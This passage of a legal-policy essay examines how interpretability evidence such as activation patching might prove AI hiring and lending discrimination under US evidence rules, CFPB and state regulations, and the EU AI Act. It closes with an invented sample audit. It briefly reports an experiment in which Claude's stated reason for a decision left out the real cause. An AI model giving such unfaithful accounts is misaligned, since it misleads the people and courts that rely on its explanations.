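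*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 American enforcement actions, including *Mobley* and *Huskey*. It reports that companies often provide incomplete or inconsistent information, either strategically or because they kept poor records. In *Mobley*, according to the certification company AI CERTs, the plaintiffs asked for the history of the training data and for logs showing which features were turned on. Workday objected that this would reveal its customers' private information and its own proprietary information, but Judge Lin ordered it to identify the customers that used certain features.

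Trade secrecy should not be an absolute barrier. Federal judges can order a company to disclose a secret and restrict how it is disclosed. For example, the plaintiff's expert might run tests on the company's own computers and take away only the results. Getting access is harder if the vendor built its tool on another developer's proprietary model, because the vendor may not have the weights. The plaintiff would then have to subpoena the developer, which could object that it had nothing to do with the hiring decision.

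Without the weights, the expert can still edit the résumé and compare scores. That may be enough to prove but-for causation if both sides agree on what the edit changed. The weights become important when the two sides disagree, for example about whether a women's college lowered the accountant's score because of her sex or because of the college's accounting program.

Companies also replace their models. Workday says the proposed classes cover six years of applications. A company has to preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but by then it may have overwritten older versions for ordinary reasons. Chien and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to reconstruct past versions from fragments of code and deployment logs. An expert could check a reconstruction against old scores. If it reproduces the accountant's score of 57 and 990 of 1,000 other recorded scores, it is probably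 good enough for testing edited résumés. It is less reliable for a pathway finding, because two models can compute the same scores in different ways.

The records needed for a statistical test may not exist. Chien and colleagues describe a case against the insurer Allstate, which did not keep information about its customers' race. Investigators can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but this adds uncertainty to the statistics. Testing the model directly avoids part of the problem. For example, an expert can change a graduation year from 1995 to 2015 and rerun the model without knowing any applicant's age, although the expert must also account for the 20 years of work experience in between.

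### One lawsuit for thousands of applicants

Few applicants could afford this kind of investigation alone, so it matters whether they can sue together. In May 2025, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over, which let the plaintiffs notify others who might want to join. Workday speculated that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people, but Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that differences between applicants could still matter when the court reaches the merits. In July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age statute.

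More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group and to reject proposed classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's position. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that two companies built the three features at issue using different training data, and that each customer configures them. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age because the data from discovery did not include it.

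Mechanistic evidence cannot answer the first of these arguments. Studying a model's weights will not reveal whether the model ever processed a particular person's application. It could help with the argument about different tools. If an expert found that the same inference about age lowered scores in all three features, under a representative sample of customers' settings, the plaintiffs would have evidence that applied to everyone whose application the tools had scored. If the inference mattered in only one feature, Workday's case for separate lawsuits would become stronger. (If the features turn out to be simple formulas, the expert could read their weights directly and would not need patching.)

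Workday also points to the plaintiffs' own declarations, in which they report rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If older applicants fared equally well with both groups of employers, the features probably made little difference. But people tend to join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so they would report rejections whether or not the features made a difference. A more informative test would compare older applicants' success at a single employer before and after it turned a feature on.

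### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

A judge must decide whether a jury may hear from an expert who has traced a pathway. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the judiciary added this standard to the rule's text in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

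In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors that judges can consider when deciding whether a scientific method is reliable. No single factor is decisive. The table applies these factors to two findings about the model that scored the accountant. The first is that replacing the activations that encode her sex raised her score from 57 to 61. The second is that a particular circuit explains how the model treats women in general.

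| Factor | Her score rose by four points | A circuit explains the treatment of women |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Good: the employer's expert can repeat it exactly | Fair: the answer may depend on the analyst's settings |
| Peer review and publication | Good for the method, but not for its use in hiring cases | Fair: published explanations of one mechanism have conflicted |
| Known error rate | None for whether the activations really encode sex | Poor: in Mahale's experiment, analyses usually disagreed |
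| Standards for applying the method | None agreed | None agreed |
| General acceptance | Likely for the arithmetic, doubtful for the label "sex" | Doubtful |

A judge could reasonably admit the first finding and exclude the second. The employer would challenge the label, so the expert would need controls such as patching unrelated directions. Fixing the settings in advance would also help the expert show that they applied the method reliably to the case.

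Researchers could supply the missing error rate. Suppose they build 100 screening models, give 50 of them a hidden penalty for women, and ask analysts who don't know which are which to find the penalty. If the analysts flag 45 of the 50 models with the penalty and 5 of the 50 without it, the method misses 10% of the penalties and raises a false alarm for 10% of the models without one. An artificial penalty may be easier to find than one a model learned in training, so the error rate could be higher for learned penalties.

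Courts have little experience to draw on. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and other sources up to May 2025, and several of the cases they found ended in settlements, which leave no ruling on the evidence. They did not search specifically for judgments based on a model's internal computation. They describe proof through outcome comparisons, regression analysis, audit studies and tests of a model's performance across groups. They also say the field lacks validated causal measures of disparate impact that would survive legal scrutiny.

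### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert presents a pathway finding. It is less clear which rule applies when a non-expert reports an AI system's output. In Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. He writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony.

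A hiring manager might similarly testify that the only reason the model gave for rejecting the accountant was her lack of experience. Such an explanation may sound convincing and still leave out the real cause, as Claude's did in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

A committee of the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert. The committee's revised draft covers the products of artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances.

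The revised draft would probably cover the manager's testimony if the employer offered the model's explanation as a true account of why it rejected her. It should not cover the score itself if the employer only wanted to show what the recruiter had seen. According to the draft's commentary, a court should usually exclude an AI result if nobody can explain how the process reached it, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

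None of this is in force. In May 2026, the committee decided to consult technical experts before any further round of public comment, so Bellin's statement that the proposal did not survive the comment period applies to the original version. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ, a coalition of companies and defense lawyers, reports in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

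### General and specific causation

Judges have long dealt with scientific evidence about hidden mechanisms in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. The plaintiff in these cases usually has to prove both general causation, that the substance can cause the illness, and specific causation, that it caused the plaintiff's own illness. Courts tend to want epidemiological studies of how often exposed people become ill, and to treat a plausible biological mechanism as supporting evidence.

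*Daubert* concerned two boys whose families blamed their serious birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Their experts relied on animal studies and on the drug's chemical resemblance to substances that cause birth defects, though none of the published studies of patients had found a link. When the case returned to the federal appeals court in 1995, the judges rejected the experts' evidence and said that, under California law, the families had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. If exposure multiplies the risk by R and never prevents the harm, it causes a share 1 − 1/R of the cases among exposed people, which exceeds one half only when R is above 2. For the accountant whom the model rejected in 45 of 100 runs, and would have rejected in 30 had she been a man, R is 1.5 and the share is one third.

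Courts can give mechanistic evidence more weight when good population studies are impossible. In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products* (2011), another appeals court allowed an expert to testify that benzene can cause a rare type of leukemia. Studies of patients could show little because so few people have the disease, so the expert combined them with evidence about how benzene damages cells. The plaintiff, a refrigeration technician, still lost years later because his evidence of specific causation was too weak.

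For the accountant, general causation would mean that the model's inference about sex can lower applicants' scores, and specific causation would mean that it cost her the interview. Specific causation is easier to prove for a model than for a patient, because an expert can rerun the accountant's application without the inference, while nobody can rerun a patient's life without the drug. If the company has stored the random numbers from her original run, the expert can reuse them and may not need to rely on the one-third probability. But it is harder to be sure what the cause is, because no test establishes that a pattern of activations means "woman" as firmly as a chemist can establish that a substance is benzene.

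The strength of the intervention also matters. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts cited infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the evidence, saying there can be "too great an analytical gap" between data and an opinion. Tripathy and Buckmann reversed mortgage approvals by steering at 40 times the natural size of the difference between Black and white names. A judge could find a similar gap between that experiment and an ordinary application.

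A disparate treatment claim, unlike a disparate impact claim, does not require outcome data, but such data would make a pathway finding more believable. Suppose that 10 of every 100 hiring models penalize women and that the analysts' method has the error rates from the example above. The method will flag 9 of those 10 models and 9 of the other 90, so half its findings will be wrong. If the analysts test only models whose outcome data already show a gap, and half of those models penalize women, 90% of the findings will be right.

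Sometimes a group is too small for outcome data to be informative, for example when only ten applicants went to women's colleges. A court should then accept a set of edited résumés, much as the judges in *Milward* accepted other evidence when the disease was rare. A pathway finding supported by neither outcome data nor edited résumés should rarely be enough, because the whole case would depend on the expert's label for a pattern of activations.

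### From a computation to an employer's intent

At trial, the plaintiff has to persuade the jury that her account is more likely true than not, and a pathway finding is only one part of that account. Suppose the accountant's expert is 85% sure of each of five claims: that the model scored her, that the preserved version is the right one, that the pattern encodes sex, that removing it takes her above the cutoff, and that the recruiter would have followed the higher score. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. Juries don't usually multiply probabilities, but the employer's lawyer can make the same point by challenging each claim separately. The best response is to establish as many of the claims as possible with near certainty, which often depends on good logs.

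Even a complete causal account does not prove intent. A test that an expert runs during the lawsuit cannot show what anyone at the company knew when the model rejected the applicant. For that, the plaintiff needs internal emails, earlier audits or records of design choices.

A pathway finding could still change what those documents prove. The precedent that defeated Mobley's intent claims concerned employers that were "merely aware" of a policy's adverse consequences for a group. If Workday's engineers had read an internal audit showing that older applicants scored lower, that would probably be awareness of consequences. If the audit had instead shown that the model inferred applicants' ages and deducted points for age, and Workday had deliberately kept the deduction, the company would have known about the treatment itself. The plaintiffs could then compare Workday to the employer in *Manhart*,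 which knowingly set pension contributions by sex. No such audit has come to light in *Mobley*, and a court might answer that Workday adopted the model for its accuracy, despite the deduction. But showing that a company knew of such a deduction and kept it is probably the most promising use of mechanistic evidence in an American disparate treatment case.

The argument also gives companies a reason not to look inside their models, since an employer that never commissions a pathway audit cannot have ignored its results. A judge could reduce that incentive by treating a deliberate refusal to investigate as evidence of knowledge, as courts do in some other areas of law. The incentive is weaker for disparate impact claims, because the plaintiff does not have to prove what the company knew, and a company that has found and removed a harmful pathway will have a smaller disparity to defend.

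## Mechanistic evidence before regulators

A regulator can question a company about its model before any applicant has sued. Whether evidence from inside the model would help depends on what the regulator has to establish. Federal agencies in the United States now look mainly for intentional discrimination. Several states still act on unequal results, and the EU's AI Act largely concerns documentation and explanations.

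### The federal credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has forbidden lenders to discriminate by sex since 1974 and by race since 1976. For almost fifty years, Regulation B, which implements the act, also recognized an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026, effective July 21.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases its argument on the statute's wording. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, but the credit statute has no such phrase about consequences. Critics cited a 1976 Senate report that invited courts to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. They also noted that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under a section of the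 Fair Housing Act that lacks such a phrase too. The CFPB replied that neighboring provisions of that act supported disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows them.

Under the new commentary to Regulation B, neutral criteria can still break the law if they "function as proxies" for protected characteristics and were "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those characteristics. A regulator therefore has to show both the proxy function and the intent.

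A pathway audit can help determine whether a criterion works as a proxy. Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes. If the auditor finds that postcodes affect the score through the model's inference about race, they are a proxy for race. If they affect it only through an estimate of local house prices, the lender has a good answer to that charge. Under an intent test, however, finding a race pathway does not establish a violation, because the model may have learned it without anyone intending it to, so the audit can more easily weaken a case against a lender than prove one.

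Mechanistic evidence is most useful when someone has left a record of their purpose. Suppose a manager gave a model instructions like those Tripathy and Buckmann tested, which lowered approvals for Black names without openly asking for discrimination. Emails showing that she wanted to reduce lending to Black borrowers would prove intention, and a pathway audit could then show that the instructions worked as she had hoped.

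The CFPB declined to explain how much weight unequal results still carry as evidence. Industry commenters asked it to declare that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, and it answered that courts are better placed to decide. Consumer advocates objected that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when lenders use AI models. The CFPB replied that proxies and pretexts remain unlawful, and that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and discourage models that expand access to credit.

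Regulation B also requires lenders to explain refusals, a duty that is closer to a pathway question than the ban on discrimination is. A lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and the regulation's official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If a language model writes that an applicant's income was too low, the lender needs some evidence that income lowered the score. Raising the income and rerunning the application would often be enough, but a pathway audit becomes useful when two explanations fit the same result.

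### When an audit becomes proof of knowledge

Lenders had asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still check their own compliance using "proxy analysis", which means estimating applicants' race or sex, typically from names and addresses. They rely on estimates because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask for these details outside mortgage lending and a few other cases. The CFPB neither approved nor prohibited the practice. It said that the necessary guidance would be "too nuanced and detailed" for a regulation, and that it had no authority to advise on other laws. In the same document, the CFPB says that disparate impact liability compelled lenders to analyze outcomes by protected group, and warns that such liability encourages racial balancing. These statements might lead a cautious lender to conclude that it is safer not to test.

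The intent test adds a stronger reason for caution, because an audit can prove what a company knew. If a lender learns that its model deducts points from women and keeps using it unchanged, a regulator could argue that the deduction is now intentional.

The CFPB's reasoning gives the regulator some support. The credit statute requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, and critics argued that this implies some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that this wording might refer to degrees of intentional conduct, such as purposeful and knowing conduct, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior. A lender that ignored an audit would at least have known what its model was doing. However, the CFPB's remark concerned damages, and the new commentary requires an intention to advantage or disadvantage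 people, so a court might not find knowledge sufficient.

Since 1996, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has protected the results of some self-tests from regulators and plaintiffs. The test must check compliance with the Act and produce information unavailable from the lender's existing loan files. If it reveals a likely violation, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the protection. The usual example is a lender that sends testers to its branches. Running invented applications through a model seems to qualify too, while a statistical analysis of past loans does not. Patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activations, is harder to classify when the model is processing real applications, because the activations are new information but the applications are not.

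A lender loses the protection for a pathway audit if it uses the results in its own defense or voluntarily gives them to a government agency. It therefore cannot show a favorable audit to a state regulator and later withhold that audit from a federal one. Title VII has no equivalent protection, so an employer that audits a hiring model takes a larger risk.

### Two lawsuits over the rule

Two lawsuits could restore the effects test. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies filed the earlier one in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. One of the companies, BLDS, provides statistical analysis to banks and governments, and the other, SolasAI, develops software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). Both companies would presumably gain business if lenders had a legal reason to test for disparities.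 The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file written arguments until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and an association of community development organizations filed the other lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. It also challenges new limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups and the narrowing of a ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). If either group of plaintiffs wins on disparate impact, outcome data will again be enough to open a case. Pathway evidence would then matter mainly when the lender tries to justify the disparity.

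### Federal funding and housing

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids race discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including most universities. Since 2001, private plaintiffs have been able to enforce it only against intentional discrimination, but agencies could still pursue disparate impact under their own regulations. The Justice Department deleted the disparate-impact provisions from its regulations in December 2025, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to do the same in August 2026 (HUD, 2026). Other agencies could follow, since the agencies' regulations derive from a set they adopted together.

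HUD's reasons include an objection to auditing itself. It argues that organizations may not know about an unintended disparity unless they investigate, and that the threat of liability forces them to pay for the investigation and then to consider race when they respond. This objection has some force against an audit meant to equalize results, but it is weaker against a pathway audit. The auditor needs data about race to find out how the model represents it, but the aim is to discover whether race affects decisions, and HUD wants to prevent race from affecting them.

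In January 2026, HUD (2026) separately proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leave the matter to the courts. According to Navigate (2026), HUD accepted comments on the August proposal until October 9, and the existing regulations stay in effect unless it issues a final rule. A final rule would not end disparate impact claims in housing, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the statute itself allows them. A mortgage lender can therefore still face a federal disparate impact claim over the same model that a credit card company could defend by pointing to a lack of discriminatory intent.

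The Justice Department's July 2025 memorandum to recipients of federal funds treats proxies slightly more broadly than the credit rule does. The CFPB's commentary repeats the memorandum's intention test almost word for word, but Cooley's *US DOJ Memo Clarifies DEI Compliance for Federal Funding Recipients* (2025) quotes an alternative test from the memorandum, under which a neutral criterion is unlawful if an organization selected it because it correlates with a protected trait. Sidley's *DOJ Issues Guidance on Unlawful Discrimination Related to DEI Programs* cites the memorandum's example of recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial composition.

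The memorandum describes unlawful proxies as intentional, so the correlation test fits a person who adds postcodes to a model to reach more applicants of one race, whichever race that is. Read literally, the test could also cover software that keeps postcodes as an input because they reveal race and race helps predict repayment, but the software has no intention. An auditor can compare the model before and after a person adds postcodes, but a regulator would learn more from that person's emails. The Justice Department (2025) calls the best practices in its guidance non-binding.

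### States that still act on effects

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections. Their guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). A national lender may therefore have to satisfy a federal intent test and an effects test in several states.

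In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate impact rule, which took effect in late 2025. Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, quotes the association's lawyers, who call the rule part of "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation". Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, summarizes the association's argument that the state pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

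A pathway audit can partly help a lender satisfy both state and federal regulators. A lender that finds and removes a deduction for inferred race can tell New Jersey that it has reduced a disparity and tell a federal agency that its model no longer uses race. But the disparity may barely shrink, as with the lender whose formula deducted a single point for group membership. New Jersey could still require the lender to justify its use of income and postcodes, and evidence about the model's internals would not show whether the harm those inputs cause is justified.

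California and Illinois have provisions on proxies in employment tools. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. This is close to what Tschantz calls capacity, so statistics can establish that a characteristic is a proxy without examining the model. The regulations also make an employer's anti-bias testing relevant to claims and defenses, including the quality, recency and results of the tests and the employer's response. Employers in California therefore have a reason to commission an audit, provided they act on the findings.

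Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The statute does not define when a zip code counts as a proxy. Suppose an employer says its model uses zip codes to estimate commuting time. An auditor could replace an applicant's zip code with one that has the same commute but a different racial makeup. If the score changes, commuting time cannot be the whole explanation. If the auditor then restores only the activations that encode race to their original values and the score changes back, the employer will find it hard to deny that the zip code is a proxy.

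Colorado has moved away from auditing for discrimination. Its 2024 AI law required companies to manage the risks of their systems and assess their impact. The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law requires companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision. If the decision is unfavorable, the company has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. The person can also ask for a human review, which the company must provide to the extent commercially reasonable.

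The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. A pathway audit could supply this, but so could a simpler analysis, and the law does not require companies to disclose model weights. Pathway evidence may be more valuable under another provision, which divides liability for unlawful discrimination between a system's developer and the company using it according to their relative fault. If a model lowers women's scores only when given a lender's own instructions, the developer has a good argument that most of the fault lies with the lender. If it does so whatever its instructions, the lender has the stronger argument.

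### Documentation and explanation in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats systems that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide university admissions as high-risk, with some exceptions. Providers must prepare the technical documentation listed in Annex IV, which includes the system's general logic, the main design choices, the relevance of different parameters, and tests for potentially discriminatory impacts, with signed and dated reports. This duty was due to apply on August 2, 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed it to December 2, 2027 for these systems.

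None of this clearly requires evidence about a model's internals. A provider could describe the general logic by explaining how it trained the model and what the model predicts. It could test for discriminatory impacts by comparing results across groups. A provider that chooses to include a circuit should say which settings produced it, because Mahale found that different defensible settings usually led to different statements of this kind.

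Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article is outside the postponed chapter, so it has arguably applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

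The right also does not seem to require examining the model. The company that used the system has to give the explanation, and it may have no access to the weights. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar right under data protection law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that handing over a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result, which an edited application shows.

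Evidence about a model's internals is more likely to matter after somebody suspects discrimination. Article 77 lets equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights request technical testing of a high-risk system if its documentation is insufficient. A finding that a lending model scores women lower because it infers their sex would be strong evidence of direct discrimination under EU law, which does not require proof of intent. It would therefore be more useful to a European equality body than to the CFPB.

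### A sample audit file for a lending model

Suppose a lender uses an open-weight language model to score personal loan applications from 0 to 100, and approves those that score at least 60. An outside auditor tests how the model treats women. The figures below are invented, and the margins of error are at the 95% confidence level.

The file begins with the legal question of whether the model refuses some women because it infers that they are women. This is followed by the pathway rule that no decision may depend on an inference about the applicant's sex. The auditor wrote down the rule, the planned edits and the list of acceptable settings before running any tests.

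The outcome data cover 8,000 applications from six months, half of them from women. The lender could not ask applicants their sex, so the auditor estimated it from first names. The model approved 52% of women and 58% of men, a gap of 6.0 points (±2.2). Women's approval rate is 90% of men's, which would pass the four-fifths rule if that rule applied to loans. Errors in estimating sex probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

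The auditor then ran four tests, each on 1,000 of these applications:

| Intervention | Refusals that became approvals | Approvals that became refusals | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change every sign that the applicant is a woman | 47 | 12 | +3.5 points (±1.5) |
| Replace a woman's name with another woman's | 14 | 13 | +0.1 points (±1.0) |
| Give women only the activations for "man" | 36 | 10 | +2.6 points (±1.3) |
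| Give men only the activations for "woman" | 9 | 34 | −2.5 points (±1.3) |

Swapping one woman's name for another's changed 27 decisions, almost equally in both directions, so the model is sensitive to small changes in the text. Only the changes to sex moved approvals consistently one way. Replacing the activations reproduced about three quarters of the effect of editing the whole application. The rest may come from another representation of sex, or from something else in the edits, such as a different college. The auditor patched 20 unrelated directions, and none changed the approval rate by more than 0.9 points.

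To estimate the method's error rate, the auditor had tried it on 40 other models without knowing which ones contained a deliberate penalty for women. The method detected the penalty in 18 of the 20 models that had one and raised a false alarm on one of the 20 that didn't. With only 20 models lacking the penalty, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25%. The auditor also repeated the main patching test with all 50 combinations of settings on the list, and 47 showed that the inference about sex lowered women's approval rate.

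A second auditor received the model, the applications and the legal question, but not the first auditor's settings or the direction they had used to represent sex. The second auditor patched a different direction, which raised women's approval rate by 2.1 points (±1.2), close to the original 2.6. This turned 31 refusals into approvals, and 24 of those were among the 36 that the first auditor's patch had reversed. The two auditors agree fairly well about the size of the effect but not about every woman it harmed. If one of these women complained, the lender would need to examine her application separately.

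The file's claim covers only this version of the model, the lender's current instructions, a cutoff of 60 and applicants like those in the sample. If any of these change, the lender has to repeat the tests. The interventions account for only part of the 6-point gap, and a state regulator could still ask the lender to justify the rest. They also do not show that anyone intended to disadvantage women. But the file records who received the findings and when, because anyone who kept the model unchanged after that would have known how it treats women.
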